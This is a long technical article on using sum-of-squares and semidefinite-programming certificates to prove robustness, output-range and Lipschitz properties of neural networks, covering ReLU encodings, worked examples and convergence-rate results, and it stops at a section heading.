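# How far sum-of-squares and semidefinite certificates can scale toward large neural networks

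## What a polynomial certificate is and what it costs

A sum-of-squares certificate is an algebraic identity that proves a polynomial inequality at every point of a set. The underlying mathematics dates to David Hilbert's work in 1888. Since about 2000, computers have searched for such identities by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, and control engineers use them to prove that nonlinear systems are stable. The method can also prove that a neural network never makes a certain mistake on a given set of inputs, because that claim can be written as an inequality over the set. The size of network it can handle depends on how fast the search grows with the number of variables.

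### From a network to an inequality

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights set during training, adds a list of constants, and passes each resulting number z through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

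Suppose a network's answer should stay the same when each pixel of an image changes by at most one grey level. A 28 by 28 pixel image has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ such versions, roughly 10³⁷⁴, so even a very long test can try only a tiny fraction of them. Certifying the property means proving it for all of them.

Let S be the set of allowed inputs, and let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival class. If the minimum of f over S is positive, no input in S makes the network score the rival above the correct class. To certify this, it is enough to prove a positive lower bound on f over S, without finding the exact minimum. The ReLU is not a polynomial, but a few polynomial equations and inequalities describe it exactly, with the neurons' values as extra variables. Certification then becomes the problem of bounding a polynomial from below on a set defined by polynomial constraints.

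### Sums of squares and the Gram matrix

A polynomial is nonnegative if its value is at least zero at every real point. Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard from degree four upwards, so nobody expects an algorithm that is both fast and always right. Tarski and Seidenberg's procedure is exact, but its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization* (Parrilo, 2000) instead uses a sufficient condition that a computer can test efficiently, which is that the polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS). A polynomial p is SOS if p = q₁² + … + qₘ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₘ. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so this decomposition proves that p is nonnegative, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying out the right-hand side and comparing coefficients.

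The squares come from a matrix. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. Let z be a list of monomials, such as x², xy and y². A polynomial is SOS exactly when it equals zᵀQz for a suitable list z and some positive semidefinite Q, which then goes by the name of a Gram matrix of the polynomial. Parrilo works through the example

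F(x, y) = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴

with z = (x², y², xy). Multiplying out zᵀQz and matching coefficients gives five linear equations for the six distinct entries of Q: q₁₁ = 2, q₂₂ = 5, q₁₃ = 1, q₂₃ = 0 and 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1. The last equation has two unknowns because x²y² arises both as x² times y² and as the square of xy. One number stays free. Call it λ and put q₁₂ = −λ; the rows of Q are then (2, −λ, 1), (−λ, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2λ − 1).

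With λ = 0 the matrix has −1 on its diagonal, which no positive semidefinite matrix can have. With λ = 3 it is positive semidefinite, and factorising it gives

F(x, y) = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

Every λ from about 0.77 to 3 also works, and each gives a different set of squares. So F has many matrix representations, but only some of them give a proof, and the task is to find one that does.

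That task is a semidefinite program (SDP). *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (Blekherman and Wesner, 2021) describes an SDP as minimising a linear function of a symmetric matrix X, subject to linear equations on the entries of X and the condition that X is positive semidefinite. If X must be diagonal, the problem is a linear program. In the example, the linear equations come from matching coefficients, and the positive semidefinite condition ensures that the polynomial is a sum of squares. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

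An SDP can also compute a lower bound on p by finding the largest number γ such that p − γ is SOS. The problem is still an SDP because γ enters the equations linearly. *Neural Sum-of-Squares* (Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example p = 4x⁴ + 12x²y² + 9y⁴ + 1. Since p − γ = (2x² + 3y²)² + (1 − γ), the largest possible γ is 1, which is the minimum of p, reached at the origin.

The bound is not always that good, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Hilbert knew that they exist but gave no explicit one. The first came from Theodore Motzkin in 1967, who, by Blekherman and Wesner's account, did not know that the question was open:

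M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

The average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y², so M is nonnegative. Suppose M were a sum of squares. Each squared polynomial could then contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy², because its exponents must lie in half the convex hull of M's exponents. Among products of two of these monomials, x²y² arises only as xy times xy. Its coefficient would therefore be a sum of squares of real numbers, which cannot equal its coefficient of −3 in M.

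The same argument holds after subtracting any constant from M, so M − γ is not SOS for any γ, and the SDP returns no bound even though the true minimum is 0. Parrilo also bounds a close relative, x⁴ + x² + z⁶ − 3x²z², whose minimum is also 0. The best SOS bound for this polynomial is −729/4096, or about −0.178.

It is less clear how much the gap between nonnegative and SOS polynomials matters in practice. Hilbert proved that every nonnegative polynomial is SOS in only three cases: polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. Blekherman and Wesner report that outside these cases the gap grows with dimension. For degree four, a suitably normalised ratio between the sizes of the two sets grows like the square root of the number of variables, so for large problems most nonnegative polynomials are not SOS. Parrilo was less concerned because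 people who prove positivity by hand nearly always do so by writing down squares. The two observations are compatible, since polynomials from applications are not random. But the volume result gives no reason to expect a large network to be an easy case.

One remedy is to raise the degree. The three-variable Motzkin polynomial, whose terms all have degree six, becomes a sum of five squares when multiplied by x² + y² + z². This degree-eight identity proves that the polynomial is nonnegative, which no sum-of-squares identity of degree six can do.

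### Certificates on a set, level by level

A network property concerns a limited set of inputs, so the certificate has to make use of the constraints. Let S be the set where the polynomials g₁, …, gₘ are all nonnegative. A Putinar certificate for p is an identity

p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ

in which every σ is SOS. At any point of S each term on the right is nonnegative, and so p is too. Outside S some gᵢ may be negative, and the identity has no consequence there. A small example is the polynomial 1 − x on the interval from −1 to 1, which the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 defines. The polynomial is negative for large x, so it cannot be SOS, but

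1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²)

proves it nonnegative on the interval. An equation h = 0 among the constraints is easier to accommodate, because its multiplier can be any polynomial.

A computer needs a limit on the multipliers' degree to search for them. Level k of the hierarchy allows certificates in which every term σᵢgᵢ has degree at most 2k. The bound at level k is the largest number λ for which f − λ has such a certificate, and finding it means solving an SDP with one Gram matrix for each σᵢ. Parrilo's thesis and Jean Lasserre's *Global Optimization with Polynomials and the Problem of Moments* (2001) introduced this scheme independently.

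Each level gives a valid bound because the identity it produces is a complete proof. Going up a level cannot make the bound worse, because every certificate allowed at level k is also allowed at level k + 1. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that the bounds converge to the true minimum if the constraints imply a bound on the size of x in a suitable algebraic form, which is called the Archimedean condition. When a network's inputs are bounded, its neurons also take bounded values, so the condition can be met by adding an inequality that confines all variables to a large ball. *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026) settles how fast the worst-case error shrinks under this condition alone, which is roughly like 1/k² as k grows.

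The hierarchy can converge without any level being exact. The polynomial (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is nonnegative on the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, but it has no Putinar certificate of any degree when the square is described by the constraints 1 − x² ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0. Adding any positive constant to the polynomial makes a certificate possible, and the degree required grows as the constant shrinks. A network property that holds with a positive margin therefore has a certificate at some finite level, but that level may be very high if the margin is small, and there may be no certificate if the margin is zero.

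Lasserre approached the hierarchy from its dual side. Minimising f over the points of S gives the same answer as minimising the average of f over all probability distributions on S, because the best distribution puts all its weight on a minimising point. The average of a polynomial depends only on the distribution's moments, which are the averages of x, x², xy and the other monomials. Level k replaces the distribution with a list of numbers, one for each monomial of degree up to 2k. The only requirements are that the constant 1 has average 1 and that squares, and squares times a constraint polynomial, have nonnegative averages. Every point of S produces such a list, but some lists that meet these requirements don't come from any distribution. In the example of F, the numbers fill a matrix W that stands in for zzᵀ, with w₁₂ = w₃₃ because x² times y² is the square of xy. An actual point gives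 a W of rank one, but the SDP drops that requirement. If the optimal W still has rank one, the bound is exact and, as Parrilo notes, the minimising point can usually be read off from W. For a network, this point would be the worst input in S.

A relaxation is an easier problem whose feasible set contains the original one. Its optimum is never above the true minimum, and the difference between them is the relaxation gap. If a network's true margin is 0.1 and the gap is 0.3, the solver returns a bound of −0.2, and the property stays unproved although it is true. A negative bound may mean only that the relaxation level was too low, so it is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

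### Degree, size and precision

The computation required for a certificate depends on the degree at which one exists, the size of the SDP at that degree, and the numerical precision needed to turn the solver's output into a proof one can trust.

*Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) points out that the degree needed to reach the true optimum is not known in advance. In practice, one solves a level, looks at the bound, and decides whether to solve the next. Parrilo explains that if every true inequality of this kind had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would coincide, which few people believe. Some true properties therefore probably have no short certificate in any format, including SOS, so we should expect low levels to fail sometimes.

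Matrix size is the first obstacle users meet. At a fixed level, the matrices grow only polynomially with the number of variables n, but the level is in the exponent. With 1,000 variables, the main Gram matrix has 1,001 rows at level one, 501,501 at level two and about 168 million at level three. A single copy of the level-two matrix takes about a terabyte of memory, before a solver starts work. A network with 1,000 variables is small, since each neuron usually adds its own variable.

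Solvers run into trouble well before that. Pelleriti and colleagues timed the commercial solver MOSEK on synthetic polynomials, with a limit of two hours per instance. With four variables and degree six, the full list has 35 monomials, and the solver took 0.67 seconds on dense instances. With six variables and degree twelve, the list has 924 monomials, and the solver failed or ran out of time. The geometric rule that restricted the Motzkin squares above cut the 924 monomials to 48 on average, and the dense instances then took 2.4 seconds. A transformer trained to guess the useful monomials cut the list to 33 and the time to about one second. These polynomials were easy to shrink because Pelleriti and colleagues had built each one from a short list of monomials. A polynomial problem from a trained network isn't guaranteed to have such a short list, so any saving has to come from the network's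 own structure.

Rounding is a separate problem, because it means the solver's matrix satisfies the equations and the eigenvalue condition only approximately. In the example of F, λ = 2 leaves room for error because all eigenvalues of Q are positive. At λ = 3, one eigenvalue is exactly zero, and if the solver returns 3.001 instead, Q has a negative eigenvalue and is not a valid certificate. Matrices for optimal bounds also tend to have a zero eigenvalue, because the solver raises γ until any further increase would violate the eigenvalue condition.

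A fixed level of the hierarchy is an SDP of polynomial size, but this does not guarantee that a computer can solve it in polynomial time, despite what people often say. *A note on the computational complexity of the moment-SOS hierarchy* (Gribling, Polak and Slot, 2023) explains why. Ryan O'Donnell had constructed a problem for which, at a low fixed level, every optimal certificate has coefficients of doubly exponential size, so writing one down takes exponentially many digits. The known guarantees for SDP algorithms require the feasible region to contain a ball of reasonable size and fit inside another, and the region in O'Donnell's example does not fit inside such a ball.

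Gribling and colleagues also give conditions that exclude such cases. If S is defined only by inequalities, one of which confines x to a ball of moderate radius, and S contains a ball that is not too small, then the bound at a fixed level can be computed in polynomial time, up to a small error. A box of perturbed inputs meets these conditions. The full network problem does not, because the usual description of a ReLU includes an equation. It falls instead under a more technical condition on the eigenvalues of moment matrices.

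For the unconstrained problem, Gärtner, Magron and Vallentin (2026) proved in *Sums of squares in polynomial time* that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a polynomial is approximately SOS, even though the same question for general SDPs remains open. Their decision procedure does not produce the squares, but if the polynomial has a Gram matrix whose eigenvalues all exceed a known positive number, a computer can also find an exact Gram matrix with rational entries in polynomial time. Here too, the running time is polynomial in the length of the input, which is the full list of coefficients, and a degree-four polynomial in 1,000 variables can have 42 billion of them.

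## Writing a neural network and its safety property as polynomial constraints

For a ReLU network, the neuron constraints, the input constraints and the quantity to bound can all be written as polynomials that are at most quadratic, so level one of the hierarchy already applies.

### From layers to quadratic constraints

Let z be the number that enters a ReLU and a the number that leaves it. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced a = max(0, z) with three conditions:

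a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0.

The equation allows only a = 0 or a = z, and the two inequalities rule out the smaller value, so a pair (z, a) meets all three conditions exactly when a = ReLU(z). The number z needs no variable of its own because it is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.

Quadratic constraints also describe the allowed inputs. Suppose the property covers every input within a perturbation radius ρ of an image x̄. If the radius applies to each pixel separately, the inputs form a box, and each pixel j contributes the constraint ρ² − (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² ≥ 0. If the radius limits the Euclidean distance, the inputs form a ball, which needs only the single constraint ρ² − Σ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² ≥ 0.

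Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, write out the whole problem for a network with L hidden layers. Let x₀ be the input, xᵢ the outputs of hidden layer i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ the weights and constants that lead to the next layer. The task is to minimise c·x_L + c₀ subject to the input constraints and, for every layer,

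xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 0, xᵢ₊₁ ≥ Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, xᵢ₊₁ ∘ (xᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢxᵢ − bᵢ) = 0,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The vector c is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, one for the correct class and one for a rival, so the objective is the score margin. With ten classes there are nine rivals, and certifying one image takes nine such problems.

### The level-one semidefinite program

The quadratic equations make this problem non-convex. To relax it, Raghunathan and colleagues collect the constant 1 and all the variables in a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the products of two elements of v. Each quadratic constraint is linear in these entries. For example, the equation a² − az = 0 with z = 2x₁ − x₂ becomes P[a²] − 2P[ax₁] + P[ax₂] = 0, where P[ax₁] is the entry for the product ax₁.

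As with the moment matrix W above, the SDP requires P to be positive semidefinite but drops the nonconvex requirement that P have rank one. It also requires the top-left entry of P to be 1.

This SDP is the moment form of level one of the hierarchy. A solution of its dual gives a certificate, an identity in which every constraint has a constant multiplier and the remainder is a sum of squares of linear polynomials. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) work directly with the dual in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. They add up the constraints with unknown multipliers and require the resulting matrix to be semidefinite with the right sign, which control engineers call the S-procedure.

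### Two neurons on a disc

A small example shows what level one gains over methods that need less computation. Let a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), where (x₁, x₂) ranges over the unit disc, and suppose we want an upper bound on a₁ + a₂. The true maximum is √2 ≈ 1.41, at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2.

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so each output lies between 0 and 1, and the bound on the sum is 2.

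The triangle relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with the smallest convex set that contains it. On an interval from l to u with l < 0 < u, this set is the triangle bounded by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The box that encloses the disc has l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bound on each ReLU is aᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the disc is √2, so the relaxation gives a bound of 1 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.71.

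Level one gives √2 exactly, and the following identity is the certificate:

√2 − a₁ − a₂ = (1/√2)(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (1/√2) Σ[(aᵢ − xᵢ)² + (aᵢ − 1/√2)²] − √2 Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ).

Both sums run over i = 1, 2. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives these coefficients, and the totals match the left-hand side:

| Monomial | From the disc | From the squares | From the ReLU equations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
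| 1 | 1/√2 | 1/√2 | 0 | √2 |
| xᵢ² | −1/√2 | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| aᵢ² | 0 | √2 | −√2 | 0 |
| aᵢxᵢ | 0 | −√2 | √2 | 0 |
| aᵢ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

On the disc the first term is nonnegative, the squares are nonnegative everywhere, and the last sum is zero whenever a₁ and a₂ are ReLU outputs. Hence a₁ + a₂ ≤ √2. Every term on the right is zero at the maximising point because the bound is exact. The proof does not use a ≥ 0 or a ≥ x. The lower bound a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0 follows from a ≥ 0, whereas the equations alone would also allow a₁ = a₂ = −1/√2.

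With n neurons on the unit ball in n dimensions, the interval bound is n, the triangle bound is (n + √n)/2 and the level-one bound is √n, which is again the true maximum. The identity is the same, except that √n/2 replaces 1/√2 as the multiplier of the ball constraint and of the squares, √n replaces √2 elsewhere, and the second square contains aᵢ − 1/√n. For 100 neurons, the bounds are 100, 55 and 10. The first two methods treat each neuron separately, so they allow all the outputs to be large at once, which is impossible on the ball.

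In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same two neurons to explain why bound propagation is loose on Euclidean balls. Bound propagation passes linear bounds through a network layer by layer, and here it gives the triangle relaxation's inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. They use the SDP to reduce the constant from 1 to 1/√2, which makes the maximum of the right-hand side on the disc √2. For n neurons, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2. They prove that for one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, no smaller constant is valid with the same slopes. A fast linear method can therefore gain some of the SDP's tightness without solving a large SDP.

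### Constraints that change only the relaxation

Level one isn't always exact. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it with the triangle relaxation on the sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε. The true maximum is 2ε. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3ε, and level one gives (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε.

Their geometric picture of the SDP explains where the gap comes from. Any positive semidefinite P is a table of dot products between vectors, one vector for each variable and a unit vector e for the constant 1. The value of a variable in the relaxation is its vector's projection on e. For a ReLU with input vector z and output vector a, the equation makes a perpendicular to a − z, which puts a on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to z. The projection of a is therefore at most (z·e + ‖z‖)/2. In a real network every vector is parallel to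 e, and the formula reduces to max(0, z). In the relaxation z can be longer than its projection, and the extra length loosens the bound.

Constraints that keep these vectors short therefore help, even if they are redundant in the original problem. The usual choice is (a − l)(u − a) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron, with l and u computed by interval arithmetic or another fast method. Every real run of the network already satisfies these constraints, but without them at the hidden layers, Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP left more than 90% of test images uncertified.

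The lower and upper limits l and u on each neuron's input can also reduce the number of quadratic equations. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs zero, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs its input unchanged. Only neurons whose input can take either sign need the quadratic equation.

Another exact way to write the ReLU is to split its input z into a positive part a and a negative part b, with z = a − b, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab = 0. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) converts earlier ReLU constraints into this form. The form also leads to exact formulations over a cone that is harder to optimize over than the semidefinite cone.

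For binary networks, the choice among exact encodings can greatly affect the bound. Each neuron outputs a = sign(z), either −1 or 1, where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) first encodes this as a² = 1 and az ≥ 0. It shows that for any binary network with at least two hidden layers, there is some linear objective on which the level-one relaxation of this encoding gives a worse bound than ordinary linear programming.

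Their repair has two parts. The first replaces az ≥ 0 with (a + 1)z ≥ 0 and (a − 1)z ≥ 0. For real signs nothing changes, but in the lifted problem the entry P[az] must now be at least the absolute value of P[z], where before it only had to be nonnegative. The second part adds redundant products. Write z = s + b, where b is the neuron's constant and s is a weighted sum that always lies between −N and N. Then (a + 1)(N − s) ≥ 0 and (1 − a)(N + s) ≥ 0 hold automatically, since both factors are nonnegative. The linear program's lower limit on a now follows from the identity

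(N + b)(a + 1) − 2(s + b) = (a + 1)(N − s) + (a − 1)(s + b),

and a similar identity gives the upper limit. The new level-one bound is therefore never worse than the linear one when the objective is linear.

The difference is large in practice. Yang and colleagues tested 100 images of handwritten digits on a binary network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to half a grey level. Linear programming certified 31 images, and the improved level-one SDP certified 60. An exact integer-programming solver proved that 94 of the 100 were robust, so even at this small radius the SDP failed to certify about a third of the robust images.

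### Smooth activations

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities describes it exactly. One can instead enclose the curve in a region that has such a description. Any bound that holds for the region also holds for the network. Raising the level of the hierarchy shrinks the relaxation gap, but it brings the bound closer to the optimum over the region, which may be some distance from the network's own optimum.

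Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas build such regions from general properties of the activation. The curve a = tanh(z) lies between the lines a = 0 and a = z, a region called a sector, which gives a(z − a) ≥ 0. Its values are bounded, which gives 1 − a² ≥ 0. Its slope is between 0 and 1, so any two neurons i and j in the network satisfy

(aᵢ − aⱼ)[(zᵢ − zⱼ) − (aᵢ − aⱼ)] ≥ 0,

because (zᵢ, aᵢ) and (zⱼ, aⱼ) are two points on the same curve. This last constraint also holds for ReLUs, and it links neurons in different layers. Bounds on z make the sector narrower. If z lies between −2 and 2, for instance, the lower line can rise from a = 0 to a = 0.48z. Intersecting several sectors encloses the curve more closely still.

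*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) fits the quadratic inequalities to the curve numerically and then proves them with SOS certificates. Each candidate inequality in z and a has six coefficients, which a convex program chooses so that the quadratic is positive at sample points on the curve and negative at selected points off it. The inequality could still fail between the sample points, so each candidate must then pass an SOS test.

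That test requires a polynomial approximation of tanh. Khalife and colleagues split the interval from −20 to 20 into ten pieces, using a constant on each of the two outer pieces and a degree-seven polynomial on each of the eight inner ones. Each approximation p has a proven error bound ε. The SOS certificate must show that the candidate is nonnegative at every point with |a − p(z)| ≤ ε, a band that contains the true curve. Eight candidates passed, and together with 1 − a² ≥ 0 they make nine constraints. These SOS problems have only two variables regardless of the network's size, and the same nine constraints apply to every tanh neuron whose input stays between −20 and 20.

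Khalife and colleagues compared this set with the two generic constraints, a(z − a) ≥ 0 and 1 − a² ≥ 0, in the same SDP. Over 27 network shapes, with 100 networks of each shape, the generic constraints gave output ranges that were 39% to 95% wider on average. The SDP takes longer to solve with the tighter set, because each neuron has nine multipliers instead of two. With 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the average time rose from 17.6 to 378 seconds. All these networks had random weights, so the gain on trained networks could be different.

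### When the constraints are wrong

A certificate proves a property of whatever the constraints describe. If a constraint is false for the real network, the conclusion can be wrong even if the identity is correct. This happened with LipSDP, the method Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues presented in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

A Lipschitz constant of a network f is a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality about two runs of the same network, one on x and one on y. For each neuron, let Δz and Δa be the differences in its input and output between the two runs. If the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, then Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0. The most accurate version of LipSDP added a constraint for each pair of neurons by applying the same inequality to Δz₁ − Δz₂ and Δa₁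 − Δa₂.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this extra constraint is false. For example, two ReLUs could have inputs of 0 and 1 in the first run and −1.5 and 0 in the second. The changes in input are then 1.5 and 1, and the changes in output are 0 and 1. The input changes differ by 0.5 and the output changes by −1, so the product −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5 is negative, which violates the constraint. The valid constraint for pairs of neurons compares two points on the same curve, but this one compares two changes, which don't have to satisfy the same inequality.

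Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is about 1. Because of the error, the original program certified every positive L, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for this network. Their corrected version keeps only the constraints on single neurons. Checking the solver's numbers would not have revealed the error, because the matrix inequality did hold. A reviewer therefore has to verify that each constraint is true of the network, as well as multiply out the identity.

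The slope argument does not apply to MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations, so *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives other constraints for them. For a layer of ReLUs, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes every valid quadratic constraint, but the description needs 2ⁿ matrix conditions for n neurons, so practical methods use a subset.

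### Which properties have a polynomial statement

A property fits this method if polynomial constraints can describe both the inputs it covers and the outputs it allows. Three common kinds do:

| Property | Inputs covered | Inequality to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | A box or ball around one input | The correct class's score exceeds each rival's score |
| Output range | Any set with a polynomial description | The output stays between two stated limits |
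| Lipschitz bound L | All pairs x, y | L²‖x − y‖² − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≥ 0 |

Stability conditions for a learned controller have a similar form. The three properties in the table cover different sets of inputs. A local robustness certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs. If the score margin at some image is m and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the answer. This bound is often looser near a particular image than a local certificate, because L must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope anywhere.

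Many properties that people care about cannot be written as polynomial constraints because the set of inputs they cover has no precise mathematical definition. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that norm balls leave out clearly visible but inconspicuous attacks and rewordings that preserve a text's meaning, neither of which has a well-defined mathematical model. One workaround is to put a generative network in front of the classifier and perturb the generator's input, which Chiu and colleagues describe as a common way to model changes in an image's content. The combined network has a polynomial description. The certificate then covers the images that this generator can produce, but whether those include the changes that matter is an empirical question.

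Some narrow properties of a language model can be stated precisely. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt can be represented by variables that the equation t² = t restricts to 0 or 1. "The model never ranks this token first on a prompt of at most 50 tokens" is then a claim about a score margin over a finite set of prompts, although attention and normalisation layers also need polynomial enclosures.

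Honesty and harmlessness in open use have not been stated as polynomial constraints. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the network has no variables for either. Honesty depends on whether an answer matches what is true, or what the model internally represents as true, and neither has an accepted formula in terms of the model's weights and activations. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and certify that the score stays below a threshold. That claim is polynomial, but it covers only the score, so the certificate would still allow any harmful answer that the second network rates as safe.

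## Choosing the degree: what convergence theorems guarantee

A higher level gives a tighter bound but a larger SDP, so it would help to know in advance which level a property requires. The main theoretical guides are convergence theorems, which limit how large the relaxation gap can be at level k. The sharpest date from October 2026.

### What a convergence rate means

For a polynomial f and a set S, let εₖ be the relaxation gap at level k. An error rate of 1/k² means there are constants C and k₀ such that εₖ ≤ C/k² for every k ≥ k₀. If a network's true margin is m, a certificate exists at every level that is at least k₀ and greater than √(C/m). Dividing the margin by four doubles √(C/m).

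The rate holds for every problem in a class, including the hardest, so a particular problem may need a much lower level than the rate gives. Both C and k₀ can depend on the problem, which stays fixed as k grows. We can therefore use a rate to compare two levels of one problem, but not to compare a small network with a large one at the same level.

Many of the proofs use what Laurent and Slot (2024), in *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies*, call the polynomial kernel method. Suppose f has minimum 0 on S. One builds a linear map K that leaves constants unchanged and turns every polynomial that is nonnegative on S into one with a certificate of degree 2k. If K⁻¹f differs from f by at most ε on S, then K⁻¹f + ε is nonnegative there. Applying K gives f + ε, which therefore has a certificate of degree 2k. The main task is then to make K as close to the identity as the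 degree allows.

The degree obtained this way can be well above the degree required. *An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube* (Laurent and Slot, 2021) gives the example f = 1 − x² − x³ + x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1. The kernel argument gives a certificate of degree eight for f + 0.1 and fails at degree six. But a classical theorem about polynomials in one variable shows that f itself has a certificate of degree four.

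### From logarithmic to quartic rates

Jiawang Nie and Markus Schweighofer proved the first general rate for Putinar certificates in 2007. Their error bound at level k is a power of 1/log k, so squaring the level divides the bound only by a constant. *On the complexity of Putinar-Vasilescu's Positivstellensatz* (Mai and Magron, 2021) explains where the logarithm comes from. Nie and Schweighofer's proof subtracts a combination of the constraints from f to get a polynomial that is positive on a box around S. The degree of the new polynomial grows as the minimum of f on S approaches zero, and the degree bound for certifying it on the box is exponential in that degree. Mai and Magron obtained a polynomial rate for a related hierarchy that multiplies f by a power of 1 + ‖x‖². On the unit ball, their error bound is k^(−1/65), so halving it multiplies the level by 2⁶⁵.

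Baldi and Mourrain (2023), in *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*, gave the first general polynomial rate for Putinar certificates, k^(−2/(5nŁ)). Here n is the number of variables, and Ł, the Łojasiewicz exponent, measures how well the constraints detect that a point lies outside S. Let v(x) be the largest amount by which x violates any constraint. Then Ł is the smallest number, at least 1, for which

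dist(x, S)^Ł ≤ C · v(x)

holds near S with some constant C. If the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 describes the interval from −1 to 1, the point 1 + t violates it by about 2t, and Ł = 1. The constraint (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0 describes the same interval, but the violation is only about 8t³, so Ł = 3.

This change of description also affects the certificates. With the first constraint, 1 − x² ≥ 0 needs no proof. With the second, the bound on the minimum of 1 − x² is off by exactly 1/(k(k − 2)) at every level k ≥ 3. Didier Henrion computed this error in 2026 for an example of Gilbert Stengle's. The convergence rate therefore depends on how the constraints are written as well as on the set.

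Faster convergence rates have been proved for the hypercube, the box where every variable lies between −1 and 1. Baldi and Slot (2023), in *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube*, proved a rate of 1/k by enlarging the box slightly, certifying f there with products of constraints, and converting the result into a Putinar certificate for the original box. Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2025), in *Revisiting the convergence rate of the Lasserre hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, reached a similar rate with kernels and found signs that their approach could not do better than 1/k². Their *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (2026) used a better kernel to come close to that limit, with an error of (log k)³/k².

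In October 2026, Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues found the best possible rates:

| Constraints | Worst-case error at level k |
|---|---|
| Archimedean | (log k)⁴/k² |
| Archimedean, with Ł = 1 | 1/k² |
| Hypercube | 1/k⁴ |
| Archimedean, with LICQ | 1/k⁴ |

The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, and therefore nonzero, at every point of S. A constraint is active at a point if it equals zero there, so an equation is active everywhere on S and contributes one gradient. The unit ball, defined by 1 − ‖x‖² ≥ 0, satisfies LICQ because the gradient −2x is nonzero on the boundary. LICQ implies Ł = 1, but the converse is false, and the table shows that the difference matters.

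Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues produced these results over several months, using generative AI extensively. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified each theorem. The researchers left the AI-generated proofs out of the announcement because they do little to help people understand the results, and they promise readable proofs later.

### The worst cases

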